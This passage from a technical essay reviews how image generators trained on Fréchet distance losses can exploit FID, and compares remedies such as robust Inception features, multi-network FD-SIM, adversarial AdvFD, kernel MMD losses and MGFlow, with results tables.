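These training runs show that FID can improve while other measures get worse, but not which weakness in FID is responsible. Gao and colleagues attribute the JiT-B result to directions that Inception misses. Their direct evidence for such directions is the noise pattern, which they optimized for pMF-B rather than JiT-B. JiT-B may have learned something similar, but the two curves would look the same if it had exploited class content instead.

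In the stress test, the generator most likely exploited class content, because IS directly rewards confident classification. The low FID is harder to explain. The features had nearly correct means and covariances, but the class predictions were nothing like those for real photographs. This suggests that the feature distribution had the wrong shape in ways that means and covariances don't capture. However, a small shift in the features could also change the predictions a lot if it lay along the directions that separate the classes.

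After 50 epochs of training on Inception features, the converted JiT-L generator had an FDr of 2.57 on ConvNeXt, another ImageNet classifier, which was better than the 50-step original's 3.49. Its FDr on MAE, however, was nearly double the original's. MAE learned by filling in missing pixels, so its features may keep more of the fine detail that a classifier can discard. This suggests that the converted generator has flaws in texture or local structure, but the distance alone can't identify the type of flaw.

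More specific measurements are possible using nothing but the saved images:

| Suspected weakness | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mean and covariance count | RBF-KID on Inception features | FID is below that of validation photographs, but RBF-KID is well above theirs |
| Inception exaggerates small pixel changes | FID with a differently trained copy of Inception, or after adding faint random noise | Much of the gain in FID disappears |
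| Features mostly describe classes | Distances on ResNet-50 and CLIP, and counts of each image's most probable classes | ResNet-50 confirms the gain, CLIP doesn't, and the class counts move towards those of real images |

The results could overlap, because a pixel pattern that fools one Inception network often fools another to some extent, and a single run may exploit several weaknesses at once. Flaws that Inception misses would not affect any score computed from its features, so finding them still requires a different network or a person looking at the pictures.

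## Can the loss be made harder to exploit?

Researchers have tried to remove FID's weaknesses by training Inception to resist faint pixel patterns, adding more feature networks, letting a feature network keep learning, and replacing the Fréchet distance. Each change addresses only some of these weaknesses.

### An Inception network that resists small changes

After their pixel attacks on FID, Alfarra and colleagues replaced the standard Inception weights with weights from adversarial training, which teaches a network to label photographs correctly despite small, deliberately harmful changes. They call the resulting score R-FID. The architecture and the Fréchet formula stay the same. Training solves

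$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\kappa}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its ImageNet label, $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss and $\theta$ the network's weights. The number $\kappa$ limits the total size of the change $\delta$ over all pixel values. Training searches for $\delta$ by starting from a little random noise and taking two gradient steps.

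Alfarra and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs, with $\kappa = 64$ and $\kappa = 128$. A larger $\kappa$ gives a more robust network that is less accurate on ordinary photographs.

They then repeated the attack that pushes each ImageNet photograph's features as far as possible:

| Largest change per pixel | FID | R-FID, $\kappa = 64$ | R-FID, $\kappa = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
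| 0.01 | 7,929 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | | 293.8 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | | 657.9 | 264.6 |

Alfarra and colleagues report an improvement of three orders of magnitude at 0.01, based on raw scores from different networks. These scores are not directly comparable, because a Fréchet distance depends on the scale of the features. It is fairer to compare the attack with ordinary image damage scored by the same network. With $\kappa = 128$, photographs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 (about 25 of the 255 steps in an image file) have an R-FID of 16.65. The attack at 0.01 does about a quarter as much damage as this clearly visible noise, so the robust network holds up well at that level.

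R-FID is less robust to slightly larger changes. At 0.03, which is less than eight steps per pixel and still hard to see, the attack raises R-FID to 264.6, which is worse than the 198.3 for photographs under very heavy noise (standard deviation 0.4).

Successful attacks on FID produced faint noise, whereas those on R-FID with a limit of 0.08 produced changes that followed semantic patterns. If lowering the score takes visible, meaningful changes, a generator trained on it has less to gain from invisible texture. Images of pure noise also stopped working, since the optimization that had given them an FID of 1.05 reached an R-FID of 340 at best.

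R-FID may be too insensitive to some real flaws, though. When Alfarra and colleagues altered StyleGAN2's intermediate vectors, the faces became visibly worse, but R-FID rose only from 113.8 to 114.3. They count the small rise as robustness, but if R-FID were the training loss, it would do little to correct those flaws.

The starting value of 113.8 is also puzzling. Two halves of the real face collection have an R-FID of only 0.006, and truncating StyleGAN2's faces changes the score by a few points. Alfarra and colleagues conclude that the robust network separates generated faces from real ones better than the standard network does. A difference in how the two sets of files were resized or saved could also produce a large, nearly constant gap, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

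Alfarra and colleagues used R-FID only as a metric. Yang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues later trained with Fréchet losses, but they started from the ordinary Inception weights, so their results don't show how R-FID behaves as a loss. Testing this would be simple because FD-loss accepts any feature network. One could post-train pMF-B on the robust features and compare its distances on CLIP and DINOv2 with those of the version trained on ordinary Inception features. I expect the robust features would reduce high-frequency texture but wouldn't stop the generator from matching ImageNet classes, because the robust network learned the same 1,000 labels.

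### Several networks at once

A change that fools one network may not fool another, so Yang and colleagues also trained generators on several Fréchet distances together. The loss adds up the distances, each normalised as in the runs on Inception alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i}{\mathrm{constant}(\mathrm{FD}_i) + 0.01}$$

The loss sums over the feature networks, with every weight $w_i$ set to 1. Equal percentage changes count the same on every network, so the generator can let its distance on one network rise by 5% if its distance on another falls by 10%. The constant also reduces the weight of the MAE term, because MAE distances are tiny. At an MAE distance of 0.02, the term has only two thirds of its full weight.

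Yang and colleagues tried several combinations on pMF-B, training for 50 epochs each time. CLIP was never part of the loss, so it serves as a check:

| Trained on | FID | FDr6 | FDr on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 5.95 | 13.75 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE (FD-SIM) | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

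FD-SIM worsens FID by 0.13 points compared with Inception alone but cuts FDr6 by more than half. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the loss includes three of the six networks in FDr6. But the ratios also fell on the three held-out networks. The CLIP ratio fell by 58% from the base generator's, compared with 10% after training on Inception alone, and the ConvNeXt and DINOv2 ratios fell by more than half.

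Adding a network to the loss does not always improve results on the other networks. The generator trained on SigLIP2 and Inception has a worse CLIP ratio than the one trained on SigLIP2 alone, probably because the Inception term pulls the generator towards changes that matter little to CLIP. Adding MAE as a third network makes the CLIP ratio better than with SigLIP2 alone.

In the 100-epoch runs, FD-SIM also avoided the damage that Inception-only training did to the JiT generators. JiT-H went from an FDr6 of 7.66 in 50 steps to 2.65 in a single step, whereas Inception-only training had left it at 10.18. The best result at 256 by 256 pixels was an FDr6 of 1.89 for pMF-H, but the ratios behind that average are very uneven:

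| Feature network | In the loss? | FDr of pMF-H after FD-SIM |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | yes | 0.35 |
| Inception | yes | 0.46 |
| ConvNeXt | no | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | no | 1.74 |
| SigLIP2 | yes | 2.46 |
| CLIP | no | 5.77 |

Measured with three of the six networks, the generated images are closer to the training set than real validation photographs are, yet voters preferred the photographs. MAE is much newer than Inception and learned without labels, but training also brought the distance measured with MAE below that of the photographs. CLIP alone now accounts for about half of the sum used to compute FDr6.

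Yang and colleagues believe that some flaws escape every network they tested. They ran their human study partly to find out whether a good FDr6 means better images or only that generators can exploit this broader metric too.

Using more networks or weighting them better might make the loss harder to exploit. Feng and colleagues match ten networks and adjust the weights during training. Their controller raises the weight of the network whose loss is hardest to reduce and lowers the weight of any network the generator is starting to overfit. They reason that people judge a picture by its worst flaw, so the network that still registers a large difference should get the most weight.

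This lowered pMF-H's sliced Wasserstein score from 2.05 for the FD-SIM version to 1.30. At least four of the 14 networks used to compute that score were not used in the loss. But Feng and colleagues also changed the distance and the batch size, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weights alone.

### A feature network that keeps learning

The weaknesses of fixed networks stay the same throughout training, however many networks the loss contains. Gao and colleagues call the result Fréchet hacking, in which the distance used for training keeps falling while image quality or the distances on other networks stagnate or get worse. Their August 2026 method, AdvFD, keeps the three fixed networks of FD-SIM and adds a copy of Inception that trains against the generator.

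Training alternates between two updates:

1. Keep all the feature networks fixed. Generate a batch, compute the FD-SIM loss plus the Fréchet distance on the trainable copy's features, and update the generator to lower the total.
2. Keep the generator fixed. Update the trainable copy so that the Fréchet distance between real and generated images on its features rises.

The trainable copy gets one update for every two of the generator's. The distance computed from its features enters the loss after 1,000 steps and reaches its full weight, 0.05 for pMF and 0.10 for JiT, over the next 4,000. The moving average of its feature statistics uses $\beta = 0.99$ instead of 0.999, presumably because statistics go out of date faster when the network itself changes.

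#### Why the features need whitening

Without a safeguard, the trainable copy could raise the distance without finding any flaw in the images. Multiplying every feature by $c$ multiplies the means by $c$ and the covariances by $c^2$, so

$$\mathrm{FD}(c\,\psi) = c^2\,\mathrm{FD}(\psi)$$

where $\psi$ stands for the features. In the earlier example with one feature, the real images had mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the generated ones had mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and FD was 2. If the network multiplies the feature by 10, FD becomes $10^2 + (20-10)^2 = 200$, though the images have not changed.

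Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features with the statistics of the real images:

$$\bar\psi(x) = \big(\psi(x) - \mu_r\big)\,(\Sigma_r + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real features in the current trainable copy, and $\epsilon = 0.001$ prevents division by nearly zero. After whitening, the real features have mean 0 and a covariance close to the identity matrix.

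In the example, whitening divides the feature by the real images' standard deviation, which is 2. The generated images then have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and FD is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If the network multiplies the feature by 10, the real images' standard deviation becomes 20, the division cancels the factor of 10, and FD is still 0.5.

With many features, exact whitening also cancels any invertible linear mixing of them, so the network can raise the distance only by changing what its features respond to. In practice the cancellation is approximate, because of $\epsilon$ and because Gao and colleagues estimate the real statistics with a moving average that lags behind the network.

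In ablations on JiT-B, whitening was essential. Without it, FID rose from 1.00 to 10.69 and FDr6 from 5.53 to 58.50, and the size of the trainable copy's features grew by several orders of magnitude. Whitening only the fixed networks also failed, giving an FID of 13.49. Whitening the trainable copy gave an FID of 0.79 and an FDr6 of 3.92.

#### What AdvFD gained

Gao and colleagues compared AdvFD with FD-SIM on six generators, starting from the same checkpoints and training for the same number of steps:

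| Generator | FDr6, FD-SIM | FDr6, AdvFD | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.50 | 3.32 | 5% |
| pMF-L | 2.09 | 1.89 | 10% |
| pMF-H | 1.89 | 1.74 | 8% |
| JiT-B | 5.53 | 3.92 | 29% |
| JiT-L | 3.24 | 2.01 | 38% |
| JiT-H | 2.65 | 1.80 | 32% |

They also report FDr3, the average ratio on the three networks outside the FD-SIM loss (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). It fell by 29% to 41% for the JiT generators but by only 6% or 7% for pMF-L and pMF-H. AdvFD thus helps most when FD-loss is turning a multi-step generator into a one-step one. For generators that already worked in one step, the gain is small enough that I would want repeated runs before relying on it.

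AdvFD needs extra computation, so Gao and colleagues also trained FD-SIM on JiT-B for enough extra steps to take the same time as AdvFD. FD-SIM got worse, with FID rising from 1.00 to 1.71 and FDr6 from 5.53 to 7.70. The extra steps may have made training unstable. This is not Fréchet hacking in the usual sense, because FID is part of the loss and it rose too.

Freezing the additional Inception copy gave an FDr6 of 11.02, twice that of FD-SIM, so the benefit comes from training the copy, not from adding a fourth network. This also answers the objection that Inception is the network generators exploit most easily, because a trainable copy can start to respond to directions that a frozen one would miss and leave unpenalized.

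Trainable copies of SigLIP2 and MAE improved on FD-SIM less than a trainable copy of Inception did, with FDr6 scores of 4.55 and 4.73. Gao and colleagues think these networks respond less to fine texture. But because of memory limits, they trained only small add-on layers for SigLIP2 and MAE and all of Inception, so the comparison favours Inception. An Inception copy with random initial weights scored 5.69, slightly worse than FD-SIM without any trainable copy.

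The method is also sensitive to the weight on the adversarial term. Raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.20 resulted in an FDr6 of 5.46 and eliminated nearly all of the gain.

Gao and colleagues show example images with cleaner textures and fewer artifacts, but they report no ratings by people. It is therefore unclear whether viewers would prefer AdvFD's images to FD-SIM's, particularly for pMF, where the measured differences are small. All their experiments use ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

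#### How it differs from a GAN discriminator

AdvFD brings back the competing network that FD-loss had removed, so it again needs real images during training. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, which gives each image a single score, the trainable copy in AdvFD gives each image a vector of features, and only the mean and covariance of those vectors enter the loss.

Gao and colleagues contrast AdvFD with the Wasserstein GAN, which uses a fixed measure of distance between two images and learns a scoring function. AdvFD instead learns the distance measure and uses a fixed formula to compare two sets of images.

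A trainable network can in principle detect differences that the mean and covariance of the original features miss. In the earlier example, one feature follows a bell curve for real photographs but is always +1 or −1 for generated images, so FD is zero. If the network learned to output the fourth power of that feature, the average would be 3 for real images and 1 for generated ones. After whitening, FD would be about 1.04, mostly because the new feature doesn't vary at all among generated images. The trainable copy may not find such a feature, though, since its updates are small.

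Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had suggested that a discriminator stops FID training from producing artifacts. Gao and colleagues tested a related idea by adding PatchGAN, a discriminator that judges small patches of an image, to FD-SIM on JiT-B. FID improved from 1.00 to 0.90, but FDr3 worsened from 8.45 to 8.90. A discriminator evidently does not always improve the held-out distances, though they did not count artifacts.

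The generator could still exploit weaknesses shared by AdvFD's fixed networks, because those networks dominate the loss. The trainable copy might also stop responding to an old flaw while it adapts to a new one, which would let the old flaw return.

### A different distance on the same features

The remaining option is to keep the feature networks and compare the two sets of features in more detail. Kernel distances do this with a function $k$ that scores how similar two feature vectors are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

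$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are features of real images and $y$ and $y'$ are features of generated ones. The distance is small when images from different sets are about as similar as images from the same set.

The kernel determines which differences between two distributions MMD can detect. *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning* (2026) points out that if $k$ is the plain dot product, MMD compares only the means. KID uses a polynomial kernel, which compares the first three moments. With the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

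When the generated values are +1 and −1 and $\sigma = 1$, two real values have an average similarity of 0.577, two generated values 0.568, and one of each 0.551. Squared MMD is therefore $0.577 + 0.568 - 2 \times 0.551 \approx 0.044$, while FID and KID would both be zero.

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD as a replacement for FID. It measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between sets of CLIP features, using a Gaussian kernel. *AtteConDA* (2026), which evaluates a diffusion model with CMMD, gives the formula as averages over pairs of images, excluding pairs of an image with itself. These averages are unbiased, which no estimate of FID can be, so training with MMD should avoid the pull towards less varied images that small batches cause in FID training.

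#### Training on kernel distances

Researchers have trained generators on MMD since 2015, but the early results were poor. Feng and colleagues argue that this was because earlier work estimated the distance badly, not because the distance itself was too weak. They drop the term that compares real images with each other because it is constant. The term that compares generated images with each other pushes their features apart, and the term that compares generated images with real ones pulls the generated features towards the real ones.

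Feng and colleagues summarise all 1.28 million training images once with 4,096 landmark points in feature space, so the pull does not vary from batch to batch. The push uses only images from the current step, because they regard FD-loss's stored statistics as a source of bias. This requires large batches, and quality peaked at batch sizes above 2,048. On ImageNet they used batches of 5,120 images and computed the exact gradient of each batch in small pieces.

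In a toy experiment, Feng and colleagues hid a two-turn spiral in a 64-dimensional space and trained the same small generator with several losses, at batch sizes of 8, 32 and 128. The generator traced the spiral at all three sizes when trained using MMD with landmarks, but never when trained using the Fréchet distance, because a mean and covariance can't describe a curve.

Kernel distances can also tie an image to its caption, which FD-loss does not do. Feng and colleagues join each image's features to those of its caption and compare the combined vectors, so a good image that doesn't match its caption raises the loss. They used this method to turn FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step text-to-image model, into a one-step model. The one-step model scored 0.826 on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images follow their prompts, compared with 0.794 for the original.

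Other groups have tried different kernels. *Calibrating Generative Models* fine-tunes with a kernel based on plain distances between features, and *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* includes a Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|)$, among its alternatives for post-training.

None of these kernels can recover what the feature network discards. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues resampled images to lower FID, KID and its Gaussian-kernel variant fell too, by almost 90%. Feng and colleagues had the same problem in training. The generator they trained on MMD with a Gaussian kernel matched DINOv2 features as closely as real photographs do, but still drew implausible typewriters.

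#### Between one Gaussian and individual images

*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MGFlow, which describes the real features with several Gaussian clusters instead of one and compares generated images with real ones cluster by cluster. With a single cluster and the Fréchet distance, MGFlow is the same as FD-loss.

More clusters can describe more complicated shapes, but the generator could still put too many images in one cluster and too few in another. MGFlow therefore assigns the generated images so that each cluster gets the same share of them as it has of real photographs, then moves each image towards its assigned cluster. When JiT-B trained on Inception features with one version of the loss, FDr6 improved from 173.56 without this constraint to 23.27 with both the constraint and the paired updates.

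They also compared several distances under the same conditions, training pMF-B on Inception features alone for 10 epochs:

| Description of the features | Distance | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Fréchet (FD-loss) | 13.05 |
| One Gaussian | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 12.73 |
| Individual images | Optimal transport | 12.58 |
| Individual images | Gaussian kernel (drifting) | 12.29 |
| Four Gaussians | Optimal transport (MGFlow) | 11.33 |
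| Sixteen Gaussians | Kullback–Leibler divergence (MGFlow) | 11.32 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and drifting moves generated features towards nearby real ones and away from other generated ones. Every alternative beat FD-loss, but the best lowered FDr6 by only 13%. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, replacing Inception with the three networks of FD-SIM lowered FDr6 by 61% and the ratio on held-out CLIP by 53%. The choice of networks seems to matter more than the choice of distance, at least when starting from Inception alone.

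The distance matters more when the networks are better. With the same networks as FD-SIM, MGFlow reached an FDr6 of 1.45 on pMF-H and 1.64 on JiT-H, compared with 1.89 and 2.65 for FD-loss. It also beat AdvFD's 1.74 and 1.80 without using a competing network. However, half of the networks in FDr6 are also in the loss, so FDr3 would be a fairer way to compare the two methods.
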